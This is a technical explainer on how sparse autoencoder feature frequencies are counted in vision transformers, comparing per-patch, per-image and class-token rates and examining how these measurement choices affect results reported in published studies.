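# Patch-Level and Image-Level Measurement of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision Encoders

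## What is a sparse autoencoder feature in a vision encoder, and where can it fire?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can use to classify, search for or describe the image. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because they are often polysemantic, meaning that one number responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A person can try to name a feature by looking at the images on which it is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found features for hens, nets and the printed word MILK inside CLIP, a widely used encoder.

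Sparse autoencoders came to vision from language models, where a text is a sequence of words or word pieces and a feature is either active or inactive on each. Counting activations is harder for images because many encoders produce one vector for each small square of the image, called a patch, and another for the whole image. A feature can be active on one patch, on all of them, only on the whole-image vector, or on some combination of these. How often a feature "fires" therefore depends on which vectors the researcher counts.

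### From an image to a row of tokens

The encoders here are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapts the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to images while changing it as little as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixels into a list, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix. This produces a vector of 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model and 1,024 in "Large". The model then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Each patch is now a token, one vector in a sequence that the transformer processes together.

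An image H pixels high and W pixels wide divides into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches form a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens, 32-pixel patches give 49 tokens, and 14-pixel patches give 256. The patch size appears after the slash in a model's name, as in ViT-B/16. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of its Base encoder that have 16-pixel patches and from 196 to 1,024 tokens, depending on the input size. Ten active patches cover about a twentieth of the image at 196 tokens and about a hundredth at 1,024.

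In each transformer layer, an attention step compares every token with every other and adds to each a weighted mixture of the others' contents, with larger weights for better matches. A small network, the MLP, then transforms each token separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLP is local, while attention is global from the first layer. The Base model has twelve layers, and each adds its output to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. After a single layer, the vector at the top left of the grid can contain information from the bottom right. A patch token's position therefore shows where the token started, but the information in it may come from elsewhere in the image.

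### Tokens that start from no patch

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put one extra learned vector, the class token (often written CLS), at the front of the row, so a ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels has 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image and receives image content only through attention. Its state after the last layer is used to represent the whole image.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) introduced register tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* because large, long-trained encoders were turning a few background patches into outlier tokens, which have unusually large norms and hold information about the whole image. A register, like the class token, starts from a learned vector that does not depend on the image. It passes through all the layers, and the encoder discards it at the end. Darcet and colleagues settled on four registers, so an encoder with 14-pixel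 patches has 261 tokens for a 224×224-pixel image: 256 patch tokens, one class token and four registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that engineers can also add registers to a trained encoder without retraining it, so two copies of nominally the same model may have different sets of tokens.

Much of the work on vision features concerns two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, whose training treats patches differently. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. An image encoder produces one vector per image, and a text encoder produces one per text. Training pushes the vectors of true pairs to point in similar directions and those of all other pairings in the batch to point in different directions. In the transformer versions of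 CLIP, the image's vector comes from the class token, so the loss does not score patch tokens directly.

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the encoder on 142 million images without text. They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. One loss trains the student's class token to match the teacher's when the two receive different crops of the same image. A second loss gives patch tokens their own training objective. Some patches are hidden from the student but not from the teacher, and the loss trains the student's tokens at those positions to match the teacher's.

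Some encoders have no conventional class token. SigLIP 2 also learns from images paired with text, but it pools its patch tokens in an attention head after the last layer, where a single learned probe attends over them (*Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner*, 2026). The head outputs one vector per image, but the layers before it contain only patch tokens. For this reason, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, trained autoencoders on the patch tokens of both SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, but on class tokens for DINOv3 only.

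### Inside the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes one token's vector at a time. Write x for that vector, with d numbers in it. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use for CLIP and DINOv2, the computation has two lines:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and the activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output z holds one activation per feature. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each column of D by its feature's activation and adds the results to produce x̂, an approximation of x. A feature is thus an output unit of the autoencoder's encoder together with its column of D, which gives the feature's direction in the vision encoder's activation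 space.

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The dictionary has far more features than the vector has numbers. PatchSAE, the autoencoder from Lim and colleagues, has 49,152 features, 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a CLIP ViT-B/16 vector. Gu and colleagues use 16,384 features for patch tokens and 4,096 for class tokens.

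The autoencoder receives no information about which image a vector belongs to or what the neighbouring patches contain. So if a feature fires in a neat outline around a hen, the vision encoder must already have put similar content in those tokens.

### Three ways to keep most features silent

With so many features and no further constraint, the autoencoder could reconstruct x well by using thousands of them at once, and nobody could interpret the result. Training therefore has to keep L0, the number of features active on a token, low. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly because L0 is a count, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

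The older solution is the L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all activations to the loss. Lim and colleagues and Stevens and colleagues both train this way. The penalty shrinks activations even where a feature is clearly present. Training can also lower the penalty without silencing any feature, by making the activations smaller and the columns of D longer. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the columns at length one. λ controls L0 indirectly, since the L0 that a given value produces is known only after training.

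Top-K replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Every token then has exactly k active features, except in rare cases where one of the k largest activations is not positive. With k = 32, a patch of blank sky and a patch containing a face both have 32 active features. Because the developer chose k, an L0 of 32 is not evidence about the images.

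Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, limit the number of active features per batch instead of per token. From a batch of n tokens, they keep the n × k largest activations. Their batches had 4,096 tokens, so k = 32 leaves 131,072 activations, or 32 per token on average. Individual tokens can be far from this average; in language models, they found some tokens with one active feature and others with more than 80. Under this rule, the same token would get different features in a different batch. For use after training, they therefore estimate one fixed threshold over a number of batches and treat a feature as active when its activation exceeds it. The average of k then holds only for tokens that resemble those used to estimate the threshold. Gu and colleagues use this method with k = 32, and Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, use it with k = 30 on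 three versions of CLIP.

A feature counts as active when its activation exceeds a threshold, which differs between papers. Bussmann and colleagues set it at zero, while Lim and colleagues use a small positive number. The choice should matter more for L1 autoencoders than for Top-K ones, which already set small activations to zero.

A feature is dead if it never fires on a specified sample or during a specified stretch of training, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. An exemplar is an image or patch that strongly activates a feature and that people use to work out what the feature means.

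### One array, three separate decisions

Every count of a feature's activity can start from the same array, h[i, j, s], which gives the activation of feature s on token j of image i. PatchSAE uses 197 tokens per image and 49,152 features, so each image has about 9.7 million entries, nearly all of them zero.

For a given image and token, the nonzero entries of the array are the features active at that position, and their number is the token's L0. For a given image and feature, the patch entries form a 14 by 14 map, which Lim and colleagues lay over the picture as a soft mask to show where the feature is active. For a given feature, the entries across a dataset give the share of patches, images or class tokens on which it fires. These numbers can differ widely. A Top-K autoencoder with k = 32 produces 6,272 active entries over 196 patches, which could come from as few as 32 distinct features,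 if every patch uses the same ones, or as many as 6,272.

Researchers have to choose which of the vision encoder's tokens to train the autoencoder on, which tokens to measure, and how to combine the values into one result per image. Recent studies have made these choices quite differently.

| Study | Tokens used in training | Tokens measured | Rule per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Class token and all patches | All patches | Mean, or count of active patches |
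| Stevens and colleagues | Randomly sampled patches | Patches that a user highlights | Sum |
| Ro and colleagues | Four random patches per image | Patches shared by two overlapping crops | None; they compare the two maps |
| Gu and colleagues, patch autoencoder | All patches | All patches | Keep the patches that hold 80% of the activation, at least four |
| Gu and colleagues, class-token autoencoder | Class token | Class token | None needed |

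The training tokens determine which features the dictionary learns. Lim and colleagues average the loss over all tokens, so the class token supplies only one vector in 197, about half a percent, and the dictionary forms almost entirely around patches. Ro and colleagues use four patches per image, which yields about five million vectors from one pass over the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. Using all 196 patches would yield about 255 million. Gu and colleagues trained their ImageNet patch autoencoder on 100 million vectors and their class-token autoencoder on two million. At 256 patches per image, the 100 million vectors equal the patches of only about 390,000 images, whereas the two million class tokens represent two million views of an image.

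A sparse autoencoder accepts any vector of the right width, so a researcher can train it on patches and then run it on class tokens, or train it on one model and run it on another. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on ordinary CLIP and applied it to a version with extra learned tokens for specific tasks, after testing that the autoencoder still worked there. Without such a test, a low count on unfamiliar tokens might mean either that the concept is absent or that the autoencoder fits those tokens badly.

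The rule for combining patch activations into one score per image can alone reverse a ranking of images. Suppose a feature has an activation of 9 on a single patch of image A and zero elsewhere, while in image B it has an activation of 0.5 on each of 40 patches and zero elsewhere. A ranks higher by maximum activation, at 9 against 0.5. B ranks higher by the mean over 196 patches, at 0.10 against 0.05, and by the number of active patches, at 40 against 1. A and B tie if the score records only whether the feature fires anywhere in the image.

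Lim and colleagues use several measures in one study. They rank reference images by a feature's mean activation, describe a single image by the number of patches where the feature is active, and report the feature's frequency as the share of images with a positive activation. Each measure suits its purpose, but they are not interchangeable. For example, a feature that is active in every patch of a few images and absent from the rest has a high patch count in those images but a low frequency in the dataset.

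## How do per-patch, per-image and class-token frequencies relate?

A feature's frequency is a fraction: the number of places where it is active, divided by the number of places where someone looked. In the array h[i, j, s], let j run from 1 to N over the patches of image i, let j = 0 stand for its class token, and let M be the number of images in the dataset. A feature is active at a position when its activation there exceeds a threshold τ, which for now is zero. Write n[i, s] for the number of patches in image i on which feature s is active. The three rates are then:

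per-patch rate: p(s) = (sum of n[i, s] over all images) / (M × N)

per-image rate: q(s) = (number of images with n[i, s] ≥ 1) / M

class-token rate: r(s) = (number of images with h[i, 0, s] > τ) / M

If a feature is active on 50 patches of an image, that image adds 50 to the numerator of the per-patch rate and 1 to the numerator of the per-image rate. Its contribution to the class-token rate depends only on the entry h[i, 0, s].

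### Coverage connects the patch and image rates

Coverage, v(s), is the average of n[i, s] / N over the images in which the feature is active on at least one patch. If there are K such images, then

q(s) = K / M

v(s) = (sum of n[i, s] over all images) / (K × N)

Multiplying the two cancels K and leaves the per-patch rate:

p(s) = q(s) × v(s)

A feature's share of all patches equals the share of images it appears in, times the average share of those images that it fills. The identity is exact for any dataset and does not depend on how the activations are spread. (A feature that never fires has no coverage, and both of its rates are zero.)

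Where a feature is active at all, it occupies at least one patch and at most all N, so coverage lies between 1/N and 1. This puts limits on the per-image rate:

p(s) ≤ q(s) ≤ N × p(s)

A feature's per-patch and per-image rates are equal when it is active on every patch of each image it appears in, and they differ most when it is active on only one patch of each. The maximum difference grows with the number of patches per image. A per-patch rate of 0.1% can correspond to a per-image rate of up to 4.9% in an encoder with 49 patches, 19.6% with 196 and 25.6% with 256.

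The upper limit on the per-image rate reaches 100% when the per-patch rate is 1/N, which is 0.51% for 196 patches and 0.39% for 256. The DINOv2 autoencoders in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are just above this threshold on average. They have 6,144 features and an average L0 of 32 on a 16 by 16 grid of patches, excluding class and register tokens, so the average per-patch rate is 32/6,144, or 0.52%. A feature with this rate could appear in anywhere from about one image in 190 to every image.

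### Two features with the same per-patch rate

Suppose an encoder splits each image into 196 patches, so a dataset of 10,000 images has 1,960,000 patches. Feature A is active on 98 patches in each of 100 images, and feature B is active on one patch in each of 9,800 images. Both are active on 9,800 patches in total, a per-patch rate of 0.5%.

| Pattern of firing | Per-patch rate | Per-image rate | Coverage | Active patches per active image |
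|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.5% | 1% | 50% | 98 |
| Independent patches | 0.5% | about 63% | about 0.8% | about 1.6 |
| Feature B | 0.5% | 98% | about 0.5% | 1 |

Feature A could respond to open water, which is rare in the dataset but fills half the frame when it occurs. Feature B could respond to the top left corner of the grid. The per-patch rates alone cannot distinguish the two features, and the per-image rates alone would make A look rare and B nearly universal.

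The middle row is a baseline in which each patch has a 0.5% chance of activating the feature, independently of the others. An image would then have no active patch with probability 0.995¹⁹⁶, or about 37%, so the feature would appear in about 63% of images.

Neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, so a feature's activations on them are not independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) evaluates the spatial coherence of active features alongside reconstruction and agreement with annotated concepts. Images also differ in content, which alone lowers the per-image rate below the baseline. If the feature has a 1% chance of firing on each patch in half of the images and never fires in the other half, the per-patch rate is still 0.5%, but the per-image rate drops from 63% to 43%. Most features that respond to objects should therefore fall below the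 baseline. Feature B is above it because it never fires on more than one patch per image. A feature that does this in a real dictionary probably depends on position or on some other property that every image has once.

A feature's per-patch rate can depend on the number of patches in the grid. If A always fills half of the image, its rate stays at 0.5% for any number of patches. If B always occupies one patch, its rate is 2% on a grid of 49 patches, 0.5% on 196 and 0.1% on 1,024. The per-patch rates of small features are therefore hard to compare between encoders with different grids, even when the features respond to the same thing.

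Fixed cut-offs have the same problem. Gu and colleagues call a feature dense if its activation frequency exceeds 1%, and on ImageNet they counted 407 dense features in the DINOv3 patch autoencoder and 431 in the SigLIP 2 one. Neither A nor B would be dense if frequency were measured per patch, but per image B would be far above 1% and A exactly at it. Readers therefore need to know whether a 1% cut-off is per patch or per image before comparing it with another paper's.

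The unit also affects how much data a reliable estimate needs. For features with high coverage, the effective sample size is close to the number of images, however many patches each image has. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses 128 test images, which hold 32,768 patches. A feature that fills half of the patches in 1% of images has a true per-patch rate of 0.5%, but a random set of 128 images has a 28% chance (0.99¹²⁸) of containing none of those images, which gives a measured rate of zero. The measured rate is 0.39% if the set contains one such image and 0.78% if it contains two.

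### Adding the rates over the whole dictionary

Each active entry in the array belongs to one feature and one patch. A researcher can count the entries patch by patch, which gives L0, or feature by feature, which gives the per-patch rates. The totals must agree, and the same argument works for the other two rates:

sum of p(s) over all features = average L0 of a patch

sum of q(s) over all features = average number of distinct features in an image

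sum of r(s) over all features = average L0 of a class token

As in the earlier Top-K example, the average number of distinct features in an image lies between L0 and N times L0, and it cannot exceed the dictionary size. For the DINOv2 autoencoders with an L0 of 32, the range is 32 to 6,144. The upper limit is the dictionary size because 256 patches with 32 features each give 8,192, which is more than the dictionary contains. For PatchSAE, Lim and colleagues measured an average L0 of 148.56, so the range is about 149 to about 29,000.

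Since p(s) = q(s) × v(s), dividing patch L0 by the number of distinct features per image gives the average coverage, weighted by how many images each feature appears in. If L0 is 32 and the average image has 320 distinct features, a feature present in an image covers on average a tenth of its patches. Reporting both numbers therefore also gives the typical coverage. L0 alone does not distinguish features that fill whole images from features that occupy single patches.

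### The class token is a separate measurement

No comparable bound relates the class-token rate to either of the other rates. The bound between p(s) and q(s) exists because both summarise the same numbers, n[i, s], which do not depend on the class-token entries h[i, 0, s]. The definitions therefore allow a feature to fire on the class token of every image and on no patch, or on every patch and no class token.

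Attention carries information from the patches to the class token, so feature frequencies on the two may well be correlated in a trained encoder. The strength of the correlation has to be measured, and it can differ between layers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained L1 autoencoders on the MLP outputs of several layers of CLIP ViT-B/32. With the weakest penalty in their results table, the autoencoders for layers 3 and 4 have almost the same average L0 (1,978 and 1,975), but their averages on the class token are 629 and 1,114.

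Some datasets of activations pool both kinds of token. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training on the class token together with all spatial tokens, about 261 tokens per image for DINOv2. A frequency over such a pool is a weighted average. With N patches and one class token, it equals

(N × p(s) + r(s)) / (N + 1)

and the class token has almost no weight in it. At 261 tokens per image, a feature that fires on every class token and nowhere else has a pooled frequency of 0.38%. A feature that fires on one patch of every image and never on the class token has exactly the same frequency, although one may be a summary of the whole scene and the other a response to a small detail.

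Pooling has the opposite effect when the researcher asks whether a feature fires anywhere in an image. One activation on the class token is then enough, so that token counts as much as all the patches together. The share of images with an active token of either kind is at least the larger of q(s) and r(s), and at most their sum. A feature with a per-image rate of 1% and a class-token rate of 90% would appear in between 90% and 91% of images, nearly all of them because of the class token, which has no location.

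### What "Avg Img L0" counts

Joseph and colleagues report "L0", "Avg Img L0" and "Avg CLS L0" as sparsity figures for each of their L1 autoencoders. They define L0 as the number of active features per patch, and "Avg CLS L0" clearly refers to the class token. A reader could easily mistake "Avg Img L0" for the average number of distinct features active in an image, which equals the sum of the per-image rates.

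"Avg Img L0" cannot be the number of distinct features active in an image, because the dictionary has only 49,152 features and five of the 24 autoencoders in the table have higher values. The largest is 94,364.62, nearly twice the size of the dictionary. The column must count a feature again for every token on which it is active.

The ratio of the columns supports the same conclusion. "Avg Img L0" is about 46 to 50 times L0 in every row. CLIP ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens (49 patches and a class token), so summing L0 over an image's tokens would give a ratio close to 50. The ratio would be constant if both columns came from the same images and tokens, so it probably varies a little because the averages come from different samples of images.

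"Avg Img L0" is therefore mostly a rescaled L0, and it adds almost no information about how many features a person would need to read to understand an image. In the sparsest row, L0 is 57.31 and "Avg Img L0" is 2,862.89, so the average number of distinct features per image could be anywhere from 58 to 2,862.

The difference is even larger at the dense end. An L0 of 1,975 means that the average feature is active on 4% of tokens. If all features had this rate and fired independently, an average image would contain about 43,000 distinct features, less than half of the 94,365 activations. The true number is probably lower because features repeat across neighbouring patches. Measuring it would require counting each feature only once per image.

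### Three counting rules in PatchSAE

The definitions above show which rate each of the three measures used by Lim and colleagues follows.

PatchSAE's "activated frequency", the share of images with a positive activation, is the per-image rate with a threshold of zero. Testing the mean activation over an image gives the same result as testing each token, because ReLU outputs are never negative and the mean is positive exactly when at least one token is active. The class token may raise this frequency, since PatchSAE processes that token too.

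The mean activation used to rank reference images equals the share of an image's patches that are active times the mean activation on those patches, so it reflects both how widely and how strongly a feature activates. A later section describes how this affects the choice of examples.

For the third rule, they count the patches in an image on which the activation exceeds 0.2. They call this count the "image-level activation", a term they also use for the average when they select reference images. They sum the counts over all images of a class to get the class-level activation, and over the whole dataset to get the dataset-level activation. The dataset-level activation is M × N times the per-patch rate at a threshold of 0.2, so it ranks features by per-patch rate, while the activated frequency ranks them by per-image rate. If their activations are all above 0.2, features A and B both have a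 dataset-level activation of 9,800, but A has an activated frequency of 1% and B has one of 98%.

The choice matters for one of the paper's main experiments. To find out which features CLIP relies on to classify an image, Lim and colleagues replaced the encoder's activations with PatchSAE's reconstruction and switched selected features on or off. ImageNet accuracy was 68.25% for the unmodified model, 64.82% with all features on, and 0.1% with all features off. Switching off the features with the highest class-level activation greatly reduced accuracy. Switching off random features, or those with the highest dataset-level activation, had little effect until many were switched off.

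The paper describes the selected features as the most frequently activated ones for each class, but it counts patches rather than images. A hypothetical grass feature that fills 98 patches in half of the hen photographs would average 49 patches per image. A beak feature that occupies two patches in every photograph would average two and rank far lower, although it appears in twice as many photographs. The experiment is good evidence that features with a large total area within a class carry information about that class, but it does not test whether small features that appear in nearly every image of the class matter as much. The comparison with dataset-level features does not test this either, because that selection also adds up patches.

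The same caution applies to Lim and colleagues' comparison of PatchSAE with an autoencoder for class tokens only. They plotted each feature's frequency against its mean activation and found that PatchSAE had a denser cluster of frequent, strongly active features. Some of that difference may come from how firings are counted. A class-token feature can fire only once per image, while a PatchSAE feature can fire up to 197 times. PatchSAE's average L0 corresponds to a rate of 0.3% per token, and a feature firing independently at that rate on 197 tokens would appear in about 45% of images. The dictionaries may also differ in what they learned, but frequencies in these units cannot separate the two explanations.

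### Counting in blocks, and counting pairs

A researcher can also count how often a feature fires in blocks of any size between a patch and an image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid of cells because they had a captioning model describe each cell separately. They averaged each feature's activation within a cell and counted the feature as firing there if the average was positive. In an encoder with a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each cell holds 16 patches, and one active patch is enough for the feature to count as firing in the cell. The cell rate therefore lies between 1 and 16 times the per-patch rate. The per-image rate lies between 1 and 16 times the cell rate.

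They used this count to choose which features to interpret, requiring more than 320 active cells across the dataset. A feature that fills all 16 cells in 21 images passes with 336 active cells, while one that is active in a single cell in each of 300 images fails, although it appears in about 14 times as many images.

The same paper measures sparsity per patch but feature combinations per image. Its sparsity score is the share of non-zero entries over all patches and features, which is the average per-patch rate. The score is 0.81% for autoencoders that select 100 of 12,288 features for each patch by matching pursuit, a method that picks features one after another. To measure combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues first took each feature's maximum activation over the patches of each image. Their connectivity score is the share of feature pairs that are active together in at least one image.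 It was 1.0000, the highest possible value, for every matching-pursuit autoencoder they tested and for nearly all the other types.

Chiaburu and colleagues interpret the high connectivity as a first sign that the features are polysemantic, but the change of unit from patches to images is a simpler explanation. Taking the maximum over patches counts two features as active together even if one fires on a bird's wing and the other on a cloud in the opposite corner. If every feature fired on 5% of images, independently of the others, two given features would share an average of about 14 of their 5,794 bird photographs, and the chance of sharing none would be about one in two million. Perfectly monosemantic features would therefore also produce a connectivity of 1.0000.

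The score still gives some information about how much of an image each feature covers. If every feature filled each image it appeared in, the per-image rate would be as low as the per-patch rate, 0.81%, and unrelated features would give a connectivity of only about 32%. The measured value suggests that features appear in more images and cover less of each one. It does not show that any feature responds to more than one concept.

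### What a threshold above zero does

Raising the threshold τ never increases any of the three rates, but each rate compares different activations with τ. The per-patch rate is the share of patches whose activation exceeds τ. The per-image rate, q(s), is the share of images whose maximum patch activation exceeds τ, so an image stops counting only when its strongest patch no longer exceeds the threshold. The class-token rate uses only the class token's activation in each image.

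Suppose that in every image where a feature occurs, it has an activation of 3 on one patch and 0.1 on 39 others. A threshold of 0.2 would cut its per-patch rate to a fortieth of the original and leave its per-image rate unchanged. If another feature occurs on one patch in 98% of images, but its activation never exceeds 0.1, the same threshold would reduce both rates to zero.

Coverage can move in either direction. In the first case it falls from 40 patches to one. It can rise if a feature is weakly active on one patch in each of nine images and strongly active on 100 patches in a tenth image. A threshold that removes the weak activations then reduces the number of active images from ten to one, and average coverage rises from about 6% to 51%.

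The identity p(s) = q(s) × v(s) holds at any threshold if all three terms use the same one. Lim and colleagues use a threshold of zero for the activated frequency and 0.2 for the patch count, so dividing one rate by the other does not give coverage. The quotient can be lower than 1/196, which would mean fewer than one active patch per active image.

A threshold of 0.2 is large relative to PatchSAE's typical activations. Lim and colleagues list an average L1 of 28.3 for the autoencoder. If that is the sum of the activations on a token, dividing it by the L0 of 148.56 gives a mean of 0.19 per active feature, slightly below the threshold. Sparse autoencoders typically produce many small activations and a few large ones, so the threshold probably removes more than half of all active entries.

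The effect would be greater in earlier layers of the same encoder. The corresponding mean is about 0.08 in layer 8 and 0.036 in layer 5. With a mean of 0.036, no more than 18% of the active entries can exceed 0.2, whatever their distribution. If the same threshold were applied to every layer, features in layer 5 would appear active on far fewer patches, and much of the difference would come from the scale of the activations. A threshold defined relative to each layer's or each feature's typical activation would avoid this, but the resulting number would be harder to compare across papers.

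BatchTopK autoencoders have a built-in threshold above zero, which can change between batches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* recalculates it for every batch, including test batches. The average L0 in each batch is then 32, apart from ties, so the per-patch rates add up to 32 whatever the images contain. If one feature becomes active on more patches, others must become active on fewer. A feature's measured rate can therefore fall because other features in the batch grew stronger, even if its own activations before thresholding are unchanged.

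## Why do patches and the class token give different numbers of active features?

Lim and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, with the same L1 coefficient and dictionary size. The one trained on class tokens averaged 25.23 active features per token (L0). PatchSAE, trained on all tokens, averaged 148.56, almost six times as many. PatchSAE's average depends almost entirely on patches, because only one of an image's 197 tokens is the class token. Raising that token's L0 from 25 to 1,000 would raise the average by only about five.

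The gap is larger than the effect of most other training choices. On a bigger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, Lim and colleagues halved and doubled the dictionary size, changed the starting value of the decoder's offset, and switched off ghost gradients, a technique for reviving features that have stopped firing. L0 on the class token stayed between 19.35 and 35.71. Only changing the L1 coefficient moved it outside that range, to 5.57 at ten times the default and to 17,570.57 with no penalty.

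For ViT-B/16, the class-token autoencoder reconstructs class tokens with a mean squared error of 0.0009, while PatchSAE reconstructs all tokens with an error of 0.0025. More active features normally reduce the error, so PatchSAE would probably need an even higher L0 to match the class-token autoencoder, and the gap in L0 would then be larger than the one reported. This holds only if the two kinds of vector have similar lengths, because squared error grows with vector length. Inserting either autoencoder's reconstruction into CLIP changes CLIP's training loss by 0.08, so the two are about equal by that measure.

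### The gap depends on the layer and on the penalty

Joseph and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on all the tokens of CLIP ViT-B/32 and used it to measure both patches and the class token. In the residual stream, patches had an L0 of 300 to 700. The class token had a far lower L0 in the early layers and changed from sparse to dense around layers 6 and 7. For the MLP outputs of the first six layers, they also report results for a range of L1 coefficients. The table shows the two ends of that range, 0.0001 (strong) and 0.00001 (weak), with layers numbered from 0.

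| Layer | Average L0, strong penalty | Class-token L0, strong penalty | Ratio | Average L0, weak penalty | Class-token L0, weak penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 3.4 | 17 | 598 | 36 | 16 |
| 1 | 250 | 3.7 | 68 | 1,479 | 89 | 17 |
| 2 | 294 | 12 | 24 | 1,939 | 365 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 417 | 7.3 | 57 | 1,978 | 629 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 406 | 16 | 25 | 1,975 | 1,114 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 368 | 31 | 12 | 1,841 | 1,285 | 1.4 |

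With the weak penalty, the class token has nearly as many active features as patches by layer 5, but with the strong penalty, patches still have twelve times as many at that layer. The layer at which the class token becomes "dense" therefore depends partly on the penalty coefficient the developer chose.

Prisma, an open-source project that publishes tools and trained autoencoders for vision models, reports L0, the number of active features, for deeper parts of the residual stream. In its all-token autoencoders for CLIP, the class token has an L0 of 10.11 at layer 2, while the average across all tokens is 717.84. At layer 11, the final layer, the class token has 1,189 and the average is 1,405, so the ratio of the average to the class token's L0 falls from 71 to 1.2.

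This near-parity seems to conflict with the sixfold gap in Lim and colleagues' experiment, which used the second-to-last layer. However, the Prisma autoencoder is almost ten times as dense as PatchSAE, and the table suggests that the gap is smaller in dense autoencoders. Lim and colleagues also compared two dictionaries, one of which only had to represent class tokens, whereas Prisma's class tokens share a dictionary learned almost entirely from patches. Prisma's autoencoder may therefore need many patch features to reconstruct a class token that a specialised dictionary could represent with a few. An L0 of 1,189 could mean that the class token is rich in content or that the dictionary suits it badly. Running PatchSAE on class tokens alone and comparing its L0 and error with those of the specialised autoencoder would help to distinguish these explanations.

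The studies also disagree on how the number of active features per patch changes with depth. Prisma's average L0 roughly doubles between layers 2 and 11. Using the same coefficient at every layer, Lim and colleagues found L0 values of 243, 299, 182 and 149 at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11, while the reconstruction error rose fivefold.

Prisma's table for DINO shows similar L0 on the class token and the average token in most layers, so a large gap is not a general property of vision transformers. Prisma calls the encoder DINO-B, which suggests the original DINO rather than DINOv2. The original DINO, like CLIP, applies its loss only to the class token, so the scope of the loss cannot explain why DINO and CLIP differ. DINOv2 has a separate loss for patches, which might have explained the similar L0.

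Comparisons between encoders are hard to interpret. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 autoencoders on the same images with five Base-size encoders. The choice of encoder explained more than 60% of the variance on five of their seven metrics, and the autoencoder's settings were the main influence only on reconstruction error. They also found that, across encoders, lower reconstruction error did not reliably come with better performance on later tasks, so matching two autoencoders on error would not guarantee that they preserve equally useful information.

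### Longer vectors get more features under an L1 penalty

The L1 penalty uses the same λ for every token, whatever the length of its vector. This alone can produce different L0 values. Suppose that a token's vector, after subtraction of the offset b, is x, and that another token's vector points the same way but is c times as long. If the columns of D have length one and all activations are c times as large for the longer vector, its loss is

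‖cx − D(cz)‖² + λ × sum(cz) = c² × (‖x − Dz‖² + (λ/c) × sum(z))

The factor c² does not affect which z is best. The longer vector thus gets the features that the shorter one would get under a penalty of λ/c. A vector twice as long has half the effective penalty, and a feature too weak to be worth its cost on the short vector may be worth it on the long one. (This describes the best possible choice of features. A real autoencoder has to approximate it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.)

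Patches and the class token do differ in norm. Joseph and colleagues attribute the spread of L0 in layer 0 to high-norm patches and a low-norm class token. Their sweep can also be used to estimate roughly how large a norm difference would explain the gap in L0. At layer 4 with the strong penalty, patches have an L0 of 406 and the class token has an L0 of 16. Halving the penalty coefficient raises the class token's L0 to 36, and dividing it by ten raises it to 1,114. The class token would therefore have as many active features as the patches if its vectors were between two and ten times as long. The estimate is rough because each coefficient comes with a newly trained dictionary, but a norm difference of that size is plausible.

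In layers 0 and 1, however, even a tenfold cut in the penalty leaves the class token's L0 below the patches' original L0, at 36 against 57 in layer 0 and 89 against 250 in layer 1. Vector length could explain the gap in these layers only if the lengths differed by more than a factor of ten. A simpler explanation is that the class token has been through only one or two attention steps, so it has had little chance to move away from its fixed starting vector. A nearly constant vector needs few features, perhaps three or four for the constant part. L0 should rise as later layers bring in more image content, and it does in both the Joseph and the Prisma figures.

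The class token can gather information and grow in length at the same time, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A researcher could separate the two effects by rescaling the vectors before training the sparse autoencoder, so that class tokens and patches have the same average norm in every layer. If the class token still had more active features in deeper layers, length could not be the cause.

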